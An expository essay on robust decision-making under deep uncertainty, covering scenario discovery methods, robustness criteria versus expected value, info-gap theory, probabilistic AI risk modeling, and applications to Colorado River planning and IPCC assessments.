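The rerun found no acceptable second box. With 787 runs and 21 failures left, the best candidate had a density of 35%, below the required 80%. But no second box could have passed, because by default the program doesn't allow a box with less than 5% of all the runs, which here means at least 45 runs. Even a box that captured all 21 failures would have had a density of at most 47%. The best candidate had 17 failures in 48 runs, 13 times the failure rate among all 787 runs. An analyst worried about those failures would probably want to run more futures in that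 region before calling them scattered exceptions.

### Classification trees

The main alternative to PRIM is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), published in 1984. CART splits all the runs in two at some value of one factor, then splits each part again, and so on. It chooses each split to make the resulting groups as pure as possible. The usual measure is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each class. A group that is half failures has an impurity of 0.5, and a group with only failures or only successes has an impurity of 0. The final groups, or leaves, are boxes that together cover every run.

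On the renewable-energy data, CART produced eight leaves. The best leaf contained 84 runs, including 54 of the 89 failures, for a coverage of 61% and a density of 64%. PRIM's box is better on both measures, although it restricts three factors and the leaf only two. The leaf requires a biomass price of at least $148 and fuel demand that responds even more weakly than in PRIM's box.

In the second-densest leaf, fuel demand responds somewhat more strongly to price, and the failures are concentrated where biomass costs at least $171. So the more drivers cut back, the more expensive biomass has to be before the policy fails, which PRIM's single box doesn't show. Together, the two densest leaves have a coverage of 83% and a density of 57%. But the tree never uses the supply of cheap biomass, so someone who saw only the tree could easily conclude that supply doesn't matter, although supply passed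 both of PRIM's tests.

CART is also useful when runs fall into more than two classes, such as cheap, expensive and disastrous. PRIM normally handles these one class at a time, which can produce overlapping boxes. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen adapted PRIM to use Gini impurity so it could handle all the classes at once. They tried it on 286 runs of a world economic model, sorted into five classes and a remainder. The adapted version produced good descriptions of some classes but none for others, including one that ordinary PRIM had described almost perfectly. They found that none of the three methods was clearly best, and they suggest using them together.

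*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* reports that studies have generally found PRIM more useful than CART for policy analysis, although CART often achieves better coverage and density. One reason is that PRIM offers a sequence of boxes to choose from, while CART gives a single result for a given group of settings.

Ter Horst and colleagues tested PRIM, CART and HHCART(D), a tree that can split the runs along slanted lines, on artificial data with a known failure region. Each test had 10,000 points and two factors, with some noise near the boundary. In one test the failures formed a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, and in the other a tilted barbell, two circles joined by a bar.

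| | Rotated rectangle | Barbell |
|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 79% coverage, 80% density, 1 box | 68% coverage, 93% density, 2 boxes |
| CART | 70% coverage, 86% density, 3 boxes | 77% coverage, 90% density, 4 boxes |
| HHCART(D) | 80% coverage, 84% density, 2 regions | 88% coverage, 79% density, 1 region |

They conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice, but this depends on how much one values simplicity, since the slanted tree scored slightly better than PRIM on both measures for the rectangle. The slanted tree needed four inequalities to describe the barbell, each combining both factors, and it never found the four simple lines that bound the rectangle. The tests had only two factors because, after these results, they saw no reason to continue with harder tests.

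### Failures that don't fit in a box

PRIM captured only 79% of a plain rectangle because the rectangle was tilted. The same problem will arise whenever a policy's failure depends on several factors and a high value of one can make up for a low value of another. For example, the number of people a chatbot manipulates might depend on its reach multiplied by its effect. The boundary between success and failure is then a curve, and a box will either miss some failures or include many successes.

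One remedy, which Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2013 as PCA-PRIM, is to rotate the axes before running PRIM. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the points are most and least spread out, and takes these as the new axes. A box drawn along them can follow a tilted region closely. Rotation can't straighten a curve, but an analyst can sometimes do that first. For example, if failure depends on reach times effect, it depends on the sum of their logarithms, so the boundary is a straight diagonal on a logarithmic chart.

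The rotated box is harder to explain because each of its limits applies to a weighted sum of factors. Ter Horst and colleagues give the example of a rule that adds 0.6 times economic growth to 1.2 times investment risk and subtracts 0.4 times the fuel price. A minister can't easily check such a rule against experience. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to these methods, describes a compromise in which the analyst rotates only within groups of similar factors, so a limit might combine two prices but not a price and a growth rate. Rotation also doesn't work for categories, which have no direction. Because PCA-PRIM applies the same rotation everywhere, it can't fit a region whose edges change direction from place to place.

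### Several boxes that fit about equally well

PRIM's box and CART's best leaf describe the same failures differently, and other descriptions may be just as good. PRIM can miss them because it makes the best cut available at each step, even when a worse early cut would lead to a better box.

*A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) suggests running PRIM on every subset of the factors that matter. With four factors, this takes 15 runs. The analyst pools the boxes and discards any that contain a restriction with a poor quasi-p-value. Of the rest, they keep only those that no other box beats on coverage, density and number of factors taken together. People can then see, for instance, how much coverage they would lose by describing the failures with two factors instead of three.

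The quasi-p-value filter guards against PRIM's tendency to overfit, that is, to fit accidents of the particular sample. Kwakkel illustrates this tendency with a resampling table for the same nine renewable-energy factors. A shift in the oil supply never appeared in the test described above, but it appeared in half of the repetitions matched on coverage and in 80% of those matched on density.

In a 2019 paper, Kwakkel also tried replacing PRIM with an evolutionary algorithm that searches directly for boxes that score well on all three measures. Kwakkel reports that its boxes were slightly better than those from the improved use of PRIM, but that both approaches found essentially the same regions. This is reassuring about PRIM, at least for the cases tested. The evolutionary search also takes much more computing time.

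### Too few runs

The slices that PRIM compares get smaller as the box does. If the analyst starts with N runs and removes a share α at each step, then after j cuts each new slice contains about

α × (1 − α)^j × N

runs. For the renewable-energy data, with 882 runs and cuts of 10%, a slice contains 88 runs at the start but only about 11 after 20 cuts. If half of those 11 are failures, the standard error of that share is about 15 percentage points, so PRIM could easily remove the wrong slice.

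Running more futures solves this if the model is fast. For slow models, Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, propose putting a surrogate between the model and PRIM:

1. Run the real model for as many futures as the budget allows.
2. Train a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, to predict which futures are failures.
3. Generate many new futures and let the forest label them.
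4. Apply PRIM to the new futures.

The box that PRIM extracts from a random forest is easier for people to read than the forest itself. In tests on simulations of an electrical grid and on 32 mathematical functions, this method needed 75% fewer runs on average for results of similar quality.

Generating more futures reduces the random error in each slice almost to zero, but it doesn't reduce the forest's prediction errors. If p is the true share of failures in a slice of n runs, ordinary PRIM estimates p with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n. The surrogate helps when the forest's squared error is smaller than that, which is most likely when n is small.

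Arzamasov and Böhm also suggest a fourth measure of scenario discovery, consistency, which is how similar the boxes are when analysts repeat the whole process with new runs of the same model. Another way to reduce the number of runs needed is adaptive sampling, which *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* describes as promising. Analysts start with a small sample, then add runs where more data would help most, such as along the edge of a suspected box.

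### Where to draw the line between success and failure

All of these methods depend on the labels from the first step. If the analyst sets the failure threshold at a cost of $10 billion, a policy that costs $10.1 billion gets the same label as one that costs $100 billion, while one that costs $9.9 billion counts as a success. A different threshold can produce a different box for the same policy.

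The choice of measure matters as much as the number. *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery* (Steinmann, 2018) gives the example of a model with two possible outputs, one constant and one that swings above and below the same value. The two have the same average but different maximums, and if the analyst compares them at a single date, the result depends on the date chosen. A crude criterion can also put two different kinds of failure under one label. PRIM then searches for a single box around futures that failed for different reasons, and the analyst may miss that each kind of failure needs its own remedy.

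Steinmann groups the runs by the shape of their output over time, without first deciding which are failures, and then uses PRIM to find the conditions behind each group. For two simple models, of an insect population and an oscillating chemical reaction, the groups roughly matched the changes in behavior that mathematicians can derive from the equations. The results for a much more complex model of shale gas could not be checked this way, but the method still found conditions that predicted different patterns of output.

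Steinmann argues that this removes subjective judgment from the analysis, but that seems too strong. Somebody still has to choose the number of groups and the measure of similarity, and then decide which patterns are bad enough to count as failure. A simpler precaution is to run PRIM on numerical outcomes, as Friedman and Fisher designed it, and look for boxes where the average cost is high. This requires no failure labels, but coverage and density no longer apply. An analyst who needs a cost limit can simply repeat the search with a stricter and a looser one. If biomass prices appear in the box every time, that finding depends little on the exact limit. If they appear at only one limit, the parties have to discuss why they chose it.

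## What counts as robust, and why not maximize expected value?

Most policies fail in some futures, so planners need a rule for comparing them across the whole ensemble. They can choose from several such rules, called robustness criteria, which can disagree even in a very small example. Suppose planners have tested three policies in three futures, with these invented losses (lower is better):

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
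|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Policy B | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Policy C | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Policy A performs best in futures 1 and 2, followed by C and then B. In future 3 the order reverses, and A performs far worse than the other two.

### Five criteria

In the formulas below, L(x, f) is the loss from policy x in future f, and n is the number of futures.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each policy by its worst case. Planners choose the policy with the lowest value of

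max over f of L(x, f)

The worst losses are 12 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C, so B ranks first. Because only the worst loss counts, B would still rank first if it lost 5.9 in futures 1 and 2 and A lost nothing in either.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimizing the largest regret. The regret of policy x in future f is

L(x, f) − min over y of L(y, f)

where y runs over all the available policies. The lowest losses in the three futures are 1, 2 and 6. A's regrets are therefore 0, 0 and 6, B's are 3, 3 and 0, and C's are 1, 1 and 2. C wins because its largest regret is only 2.

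Regret depends on which other policies people have proposed, so, oddly, adding a policy that nobody will adopt can change which one is chosen. Suppose someone adds a drastic policy D, with losses of 9, 9 and 1. D's largest regret is 8, so it isn't chosen. But it lowers the best available loss in future 3 from 6 to 1, which raises the largest regret to 11 for A, 7 for C and 5 for B. The choice then moves from C to B.

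In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) count this against regret and recommend a fixed standard instead. They add that an unavoidable catastrophe has zero regret but is no less catastrophic. RAND's 2003 study defended regret by arguing that decision makers don't want their choices to look foolish in hindsight. Officials may well think this way, but that is a weak reason to let a hopeless proposal affect the choice between two serious ones.

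The economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule mixes the worst case with the best case:

α × max over f of L(x, f) + (1 − α) × min over f of L(x, f)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how pessimistic the decision maker is. A scores 1 + 11α, B scores 4 + 2α and C scores 2 + 6α. Lower scores are better, so A is best if α is below 0.2, C if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and B if it is above 0.5.

A much older rule, which decision theorists credit to Laplace, gives every future equal weight and compares the averages:

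(1/n) × sum over f of L(x, f)

A and B both average 5, while C averages about 4.3 and wins.

The domain criterion, or satisficing criterion, sets a standard s and compares policies by the share of futures in which they meet it:

(number of futures in which L(x, f) ≤ s) / n

If the standard is a loss of at most 2, A meets it in two futures, C in one and B in none, so A wins. If the standard is 6, B meets it in every future and wins. At 5, all three policies meet it in two futures and tie. C does not win outright at any standard, although it is the choice under both minimax regret and equal weights.

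A weakness of satisficing is that it can't rank policies that all meet the standard. If the standard is a loss of at most 12, all three policies pass in every case, but so would a policy that lost 12 every time. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the standard as only a necessary condition, so that planners can still reject a policy that does worse than another in every case.

### Why the criteria disagree

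McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain these disagreements by splitting each criterion into three transformations:

1. Convert the results. Planners can keep the original losses, turn them into regrets, or record only whether each one meets a standard.
2. Select futures. A criterion may use all of them, only the worst, or some other subset.
3. Combine the selected results into one number, for example by averaging them.

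| Criterion | Converted to | Futures selected | Combined by | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Unchanged | Worst | Nothing to combine | B |
| Minimax regret | Regret | Worst | Nothing to combine | C |
| Hurwicz | Unchanged | Best and worst | Weighted average | A, C or B, depending on α |
| Equal weights | Unchanged | All | Average | C |
| Satisficing | Pass or fail | All | Average | A at a standard of 2, B at 6 |

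Worst case and minimax regret differ only in the conversion, and that is enough to change the choice from B to C.

McPhail and colleagues also advise on choosing a criterion. A city that must not run out of water has a hard requirement, so satisficing suits it. If its planners worry more about building expensive plants they won't need, they might use regret instead, measured in cost. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight planners should give to extreme futures.

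They tested how often criteria disagree in three case studies:

- Southern Adelaide, Australia: 72 plans for adding to the water supply, with options such as desalination plants and rainwater tanks, in 125 climate scenarios. The measure was the share of years in which supply met demand.
- Lake Como, Italy: 19 rules for releasing water from the lake, in 28 climate scenarios. The measures were protection against floods and supply for irrigation, which conflict because storing more water for the summer raises the flood risk.
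- The Waas, an invented river modeled on a Dutch branch of the Rhine: 11 long-term plans for flood protection, in 3,000 scenarios. The measures were damage and deaths.

For each pair of criteria, they calculated the percentage of pairs of policies that both criteria ranked in the same order. Some of the results were:

| | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas damage | Waas deaths |
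|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and equal weights | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Minimax regret and equal weights | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

Different criteria mostly give similar rankings, even criteria as different as minimax regret and equal weights. The worst-case criterion did badly in Adelaide because many plans had zero reliability in their worst scenario, so it ranked them as equal even though they differed a lot in the other scenarios. This is a practical reason not to rely on the worst case when there is a future in which almost every policy fails.

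The way a criterion combines results mattered most. One criterion in the study measures how sharply a policy's results cluster, and it agreed with equal weights on only 9% of the pairs in Adelaide. Such criteria need care because they can reward steady results even when those results are poor. A policy that lost 12 in every future would be perfectly steady, but policy A never loses more than 12 and usually does far better.

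Even when two criteria agree closely, they can choose different plans. The 11 Waas plans form 55 pairs, so 98% agreement means the criteria disagreed about one pair, which could be the top two. The published comparisons also leave out satisficing, where the choice of standard can matter as much as the choice of criterion.

### The case for expected value

Many decision theorists would reject all five criteria. They would assign a probability to each future, multiply each loss by it, add up the results and choose the policy with the lowest total. Let p be the probability of future 3, and let futures 1 and 2 be equally likely. The expected losses are then:

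- A: 1.5 + 10.5p
- B: 4.5 + 1.5p
- C: 2.5 + 5.5p

A is best if p is below 0.2, C if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and B if it is above 0.5. Planners who choose B because of its worst case are therefore acting as if future 3 were more likely than not. If they don't believe that, it is hard to see why they should accept an extra loss of 3 in each of the other futures.

This holds beyond the example. Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, a policy maximizes expected value for some set of probabilities unless another policy, or a random mix of policies, does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. So planners who refuse to state probabilities still choose as if they had some, and their refusal makes it harder for anyone to compare those probabilities with the evidence.

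The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't settle the probabilities. He still advises using expected value: "do your best with probabilities and values". Making a rough estimate at least requires the planner to consider how likely future 3 is.

Satisficing implicitly uses probabilities, because counting futures gives each of them equal weight. It is the same as Laplace's rule with a score of 1 for every acceptable result and 0 for every other. The weight a possibility gets therefore depends on how analysts sampled it. If they had included three slightly different versions of future 3 instead of one, A would meet the standard of 2 in only two of five futures, no longer a majority. The equal-weights choice would also change from C to B, even though nothing about the world had changed.

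The same thing happens with a continuous factor. Suppose a policy works only while reach is below 10%, and reach could be anywhere from 1% to 40%. If analysts sample reach evenly, the policy succeeds in 23% of futures. If they sample it evenly on a logarithmic scale, it succeeds in 62%. Worst case and minimax regret don't depend on these counts, but they do depend on which extreme futures the analysts include.

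The domain criterion had this problem from the start. In the original version, Martin Starr counted every way of dividing probability among the futures, rather than the futures themselves. Starr treated all of these divisions as equally likely and chose the policy that was best under the largest share of them. In the example, that policy is C, which is best under 39% of the divisions, compared with 36% for A and 25% for B.

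Savage's general objection to probabilities of probabilities is that they average out to ordinary ones. The average of all Starr's divisions gives each of the three futures a probability of one third. A planner who accepts the method has therefore assigned precise probabilities after all, the same ones that Laplace's rule uses.

Starr's version is also vulnerable to vote-splitting, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out. If planners add a near copy of C, each version gets about a fifth of the divisions, and A wins. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which each voter can name only one candidate. Satisficing is more like approval voting, where voters can support every candidate they find acceptable, so adding the copy doesn't reduce support for the original.

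### Sets of probabilities and flip points

One reply to the expected-value argument is to use a set of probabilities. Suppose the evidence suggests that p is between 0.1 and 0.4 but doesn't favor any value in that range. B is never the best policy in this range, so planners can drop it without choosing a single value of p. A's expected loss runs from about 2.6 to 5.7, and C's from about 3.1 to 4.7. If planners want an expected loss of at most 5, only C achieves it throughout the range.

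Mogensen and Thorstad consider whether a set of probabilities escapes Savage's objection. It might, if none of the probabilities in the set is the true one. The set would then describe vague evidence, and measuring how much of the set favors a policy wouldn't be estimating a probability. But writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a true value. This defense also doesn't help anyone who counts futures directly, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad call the objection "harder to evade" in that case, and it seems correct.

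Planners can also look for flip points, the probabilities at which the best choice changes. In the example, these are 0.2 and 0.5, or odds of one to four and even odds. They don't depend on how likely future 1 is compared with future 2, because every policy loses exactly 1 more in future 2 than in future 1. Robalino and Lempert used the same idea to calculate the odds that would justify adding a subsidy to a carbon tax.

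Flip points are particularly useful to a group. Broome's advice works for one person, but a committee has several best guesses. If one member thinks p is 0.25 and another thinks it is 0.45, they can both support C and stop arguing. If their estimates are 0.1 and 0.3, they know that their disagreement matters and that they need to settle whether p is above or below 0.2.

They can also see how much a mistake would matter. Suppose their best guess for p is 0.15, which favors A. If the guess is right, choosing C instead of A raises their expected loss by only 0.25. If p is really 0.4, choosing C lowers it by 1. C therefore looks like a good hedge against a wrong guess.

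Supporters of expected value have a good answer to this. Someone who thinks p could easily be 0.4 doesn't really have a best guess of 0.15. If the two values seem equally likely, the probability to use is 0.275, and maximizing expected value already leads to choosing C. Supporters can also calculate flip points, and usually call this sensitivity analysis.

The remaining disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. A final choice between A and C implies a view about p, but that view can be rough, as it was for the committee members who agreed on C.

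There is no track record yet to help settle the matter. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the policies in question play out over periods too long for anyone to observe whether robust methods led to better policies.

### A town and its lake

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) used a simple simulation to compare robust choice with expected utility and with precaution. A town wants economic development, which will send phosphorus into its clear lake. If the concentration passes a threshold, which nobody knows exactly, the lake turns cloudy, possibly permanently.

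Let X be this year's concentration. Next year's is

0.2X + natural inflow + the town's pollution

and once X reaches the threshold, the lake also recycles 0.25 units of phosphorus a year. The natural inflow varies around 0.1. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise that rebuilds the model, describes a town whose scientists think the threshold is probably around 0.8 but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. If the town trusts this estimate completely, its best strategy starts with 0.31 units of pollution a year. That alone would bring the lake to a concentration of about 0.51.

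If the threshold is 0.3, the lake turns cloudy and stays that way. Even if the town then stopped polluting, natural inflow and recycling would hold the concentration at about 0.44. A cloudy year lowers utility by 10 units, while the initial pollution adds about 0.3 a year. In the exercise, the strategy's regret in this case is 293. A very cautious strategy has a regret of only 8 if the threshold is 0.9.

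With just these two strategies and two thresholds, the first strategy is the better choice for the town only if the odds favor the high threshold by more than about 37 to 1. That figure is rough, because the instructor couldn't fully reproduce the original results and read the cautious strategy's settings off a graph. Still, even a quite good best estimate may not be good enough to act on when an error would do this much harm.

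Lempert and Collins tried three versions of robustness. One gives up some performance under the best-guess probabilities in return for less dependence on them. It chooses the strategy with the lowest value of

z × (expected regret under the best guess) + (1 − z) × (expected regret under the worst probabilities)

where z, between 0 and 1, is the town's confidence in its best guess. At z = 1 this ranks strategies exactly as expected utility does, and at z = 0 only the worst case matters. Another version looks for acceptably low regret across many possible thresholds, and the last one tries to keep options open.

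All three led to similar strategies. This is reassuring but perhaps less surprising than it sounds, since at least two of them start by converting the results into regrets. Lempert and Collins conclude that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough alternatives. The number of alternatives matters because if the town could choose only between heavy pollution and none, it would have no moderately cautious strategy to find.

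The precautionary principle also favors caution here, but it is less specific. As summarized in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the 1992 UN climate convention holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions against threats of serious or irreversible damage. By that standard, the town shouldn't wait for proof before acting, but the principle doesn't specify whether to allow 0.3 units of pollution, 0.1 or none. Lempert and Collins see their robust approaches as a way to keep the spirit of the principle while making it quantitative.

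### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory is another attempt to do without probabilities. Given a best estimate of an uncertain factor and a standard for the outcome, the robustness of a policy is

the largest h for which the policy meets the standard at every value within a distance h of the estimate

We can apply the theory to the three policies by treating p as the uncertain factor. Suppose the estimate of p is 0.1 and the standard is an expected loss of at most 5. A and B meet the standard until p reaches about 0.33, and C meets it until about 0.45. Their robustness is therefore 0.23, 0.23 and 0.35, so C is the most robust. If the standard is 3 instead, only A meets it at the estimate, so A is the most robust.

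Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend this approach as a general standard of rational choice. They argue that trying to maximize utility can be self-deceptive when the probabilities are unknown, and that it is better to ask what outcome would be good enough and choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

But info-gap theory measures the distance from the best estimate to the nearest failure, not the widest set of circumstances. Suppose a factor could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the best estimate is 10. One policy fails only between 12 and 14, while another fails everywhere above 20. The first has a robustness of 2 and the second 10, so the second ranks higher, even though it fails across 80% of the range and the first across only 2%.

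In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), Moshe Sniedovich shows that info-gap robustness is a special case of Wald's worst-case rule, applied to the neighborhood of one estimate. He argues that it therefore can't deal with severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be far off. McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap theory out of their comparison for the same reason, and also object that it expands the uncertainty in every factor at the same rate.

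Giving more attention to values near the best available estimate is reasonable if they are also more likely, but that justification relies on probability. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* quotes a 2013 paper by Hayes and colleagues, who similarly argue that users of the theory appeal to plausibility in an "ad hoc manner" that contradicts its premise. Info-gap analysis still works well for checking how much error a fairly good estimate can tolerate. It is a poor guide when people disagree about the estimate itself, as they do about the effects of AI persuasion.

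### Probabilistic models of AI risk

The leading proposals for quantifying AI risk rely on probabilities. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe risk modeling as building scenarios that trace each causal step from a hazard, such as a dangerous capability, to harm, and then estimating how likely and how severe that harm is. In one arrangement they propose, developers would do this modeling, independent experts would audit it, and regulators would compare the results with levels of risk that society had decided to tolerate.

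Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real tradeoffs. If they are right, the same objection applies to robust methods. A regulator who has only a list of conditions in which a safeguard fails can't work out how much to spend on preventing them.

The approach comes from industries such as nuclear power. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, compares two current proposals for AI. One estimates risk scenario by scenario. The other sets thresholds for unacceptable risk using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

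Links between events can greatly change the risk. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail 1% of the time. If the second fails half the time when the first has failed, perhaps because the same trick defeats both, then both fail 5% of the time. A Bayesian network can represent these dependencies, and analysts can update it as they learn from tests and incidents. According to Touzet and colleagues, published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook them.

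Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as nuclear engineers can for a reactor, because AI systems operate in open-ended settings. They also note that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated probabilities and disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it, and there is no consensus on what it would be. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so a model of manipulation would need its own scenarios and evidence.

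Touzet and colleagues add that published estimates mostly measure what AI models can do. A capability score is an input to a risk model, and analysts still have to work out who would use the capability, against whom and with what result. For manipulation, these are questions about reach, effect and persistence, and the answers are disputed.

Planners can use both approaches, because a probability estimate is more useful once they know the flip points. If a risk model put the probability of future 3 between 5% and 15%, planners could choose A without a more precise estimate. If the range were 10% to 40%, they could rule out B and focus their research on whether the probability is above 20%.

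## Where have these methods been used, and how far have they reached AI policy?

RDM came into water planning through research projects and is now a fairly routine tool there. The Water Utility Climate Alliance, a group of ten large American utilities, recommends such methods for long-term planning. One of the most extensive uses of RDM in a public planning study concerned the Colorado River.

### The Colorado River Basin study

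The Colorado River supplies water to almost 40 million people in seven American states and irrigates about 5.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of water a year equally between four upstream states (the Upper Basin) and three downstream states (the Lower Basin). An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. A 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year. These promises add up to 16.5 million acre-feet, slightly more than the river's average natural flow of about 16.4 million between 1906 and 2011. The Upper Basin has never used its full share, which has helped to hide the shortfall.

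In 2010 the seven states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river with them, began a study of the next 50 years. According to RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012), the states and the bureau jointly funded and managed the study, and RAND researchers joined a team of bureau staff and outside consultants. Tribes, farmers, city water suppliers, power users and conservation groups also took part. The bureau first had RAND test RDM in a pilot, then adopted it for the parts of the study on vulnerabilities and remedies.

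The team used the bureau's existing simulation, which covers the river and 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060. The analysts ran it with 1,959 sequences of streamflow, some based on measurements, some on reconstructions of the distant past and some on climate models. They combined these with six scenarios for water demand and two assumptions about how the bureau would operate Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the two largest reservoirs, after 2026, for a total of 23,508 futures.

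The study tracked many measures, including hydropower, recreation and wildlife habitat, but the search for vulnerabilities focused on two failures. The Upper Basin fails if it lets less water flow downstream over ten years than the 75 million acre-feet the 1922 agreement requires. The Lower Basin fails if the surface of Lake Mead drops below 1,000 feet above sea level.

Scenario discovery showed that the Lower Basin is vulnerable when the river's long-term average flow is below 15 million acre-feet a year and flow also averages below 13 million during an eight-year drought. Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so even a planner who distrusted climate models had reason to worry. The climate projections, all at least 2°F warmer than the past, led to the same conditions whenever precipitation was less than 105% of its historical average, so a little extra rain and snow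 wouldn't make up for the heat. The Upper Basin's main vulnerability appeared only in projections of a declining river.

### Building only when the river gets low

The public sent in more than 150 ideas for closing the gap, which ranged from water-saving programs to importing icebergs. With help from the participants, the team combined the more practical ones into four portfolios:

| Portfolio | Aim | Typical options |
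|---|---|---|
| A | The widest choice | Everything in B or C |
| B | Reliable supply from proven technology | Ocean desalination, water imported from the Missouri River |
| C | Low environmental impact | Rainwater harvesting, reuse of household water, a water bank for the Upper Basin |
| D | Options acceptable under both approaches | Only what B and C share, such as conservation and wastewater reuse |

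The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) first tested what would happen if the states built everything in portfolio A as soon as possible. For some measures, the share of years with a failure fell from over 50% to as low as 5%. But in wetter futures, much of this construction would waste money.

The analysts therefore also simulated a manager who checks lake levels and recent streamflow every year and starts the next project only when they cross a preset threshold, called a signpost. For example, a Lake Mead level of 1,040 feet and a five-year average flow of 13.35 million acre-feet gave three years' warning of a drop below 1,000 feet. This adaptive version of the plan cost over 25% less per year by 2060.

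Three years is a short time to plan and build a desalination plant, and the bureau acknowledges that its signposts didn't show when feasibility studies, permits or construction would have to begin. This preparation would have to start well before the signpost is reached, even for projects that may never be needed, so the real saving could be smaller than 25%.

No portfolio was best overall. B protected the Lower Basin at least as well as any other, while A and C did better for the Upper Basin, largely because of the water bank. After 2026, the portfolios cut failures by half or more in every category except flood control, which got slightly worse because fuller reservoirs have less room for floodwater. By 2060 they would cost about $2 billion to $5 billion a year, and perhaps $7 billion in the futures based on climate models.

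### What the states and the bureau decided

The bureau's report states that the study "does not result in a decision" about how to deal with future shortages. But all four portfolios relied on saving a million acre-feet a year in cities and another million on farms, so the parties could start on conservation without choosing a portfolio. They later began developing the options that carried the least regret. This is a modest result for a study of 23,508 futures, and many participants would probably have supported conservation anyway.

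In 2015, Evan Bloom used the same simulation to look for the flip point at which these options would stop being enough. He found that if the chance of a severely declining river is about 30% or more, the basin will probably need more radical measures, such as new pricing and water markets.

Adaptive plans depend on learning which future is unfolding, and Bloom also modeled how a planner would do this. The planner begins in 2012 with a 50% probability of a declining river, 25% of a severely declining one and 25% of anything milder. The flow then falls until its average since 2012 is about 12 million acre-feet a year, which is the severe case. By 2040, after almost three decades of accurate measurements, the planner has ruled out the milder futures but still isn't certain that the decline is severe.

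The drought lasted longer and was more severe than expected, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). The current rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead expire at the end of 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation again used methods for deep uncertainty to compare possible replacements. Its January 2026 draft says that the Colorado River will probably get drier but that scientists don't agree on how likely each future is. The draft's summary, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilize the reservoirs.

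*Reclamation Releases Colorado River FEIS* (Water Resources Research Center, 2026) reports that the parties still had no consensus on long-term rules when the final environmental impact statement came out on July 31. The federal government issued a decision anyway three weeks later. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026), in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, announced a ten-year framework with a broad range of possible operations, but detailed guidelines for only the first two years.

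Short-term rules inside a flexible long-term framework are much like what an RDM analyst would recommend. But RDM's supporters also hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do, and this didn't happen on the Colorado River after more than a decade of using these methods. A likely reason is that the parties have conflicting interests as well as different expectations. Even when simulations show how much water would be missing in a dry future, some parties still have to accept cuts.

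### Use in climate assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for 195 governments, has gradually taken up these ideas. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) traces the change through six rounds of reports. In its 1990 report, the IPCC acknowledged that climate forecasts were uncertain but expressed confidence that the uncertainty would shrink. In its 1995 report, it allowed for surprises that might make some predictions inherently unreliable.

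For its 2001 report, the IPCC gave authors guidance that tied levels of confidence to probabilities, such as 33% to 67% for "medium confidence". The report sorted climate risks into five categories instead of combining them into a single figure. In the last two assessment rounds, the IPCC has treated climate change as a risk management problem, and its definition of risk now covers cases where the probabilities are unknown or disputed.

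Lempert and colleagues conclude that the IPCC has increasingly drawn on methods for deep uncertainty, "but not always explicitly, clearly, or comprehensively". Most of these researchers have written for the IPCC, and Lempert helped to develop RDM, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it. Because the IPCC doesn't choose policies, its reports can show that these methods have changed how experts describe uncertainty, but not whether decisions have improved.

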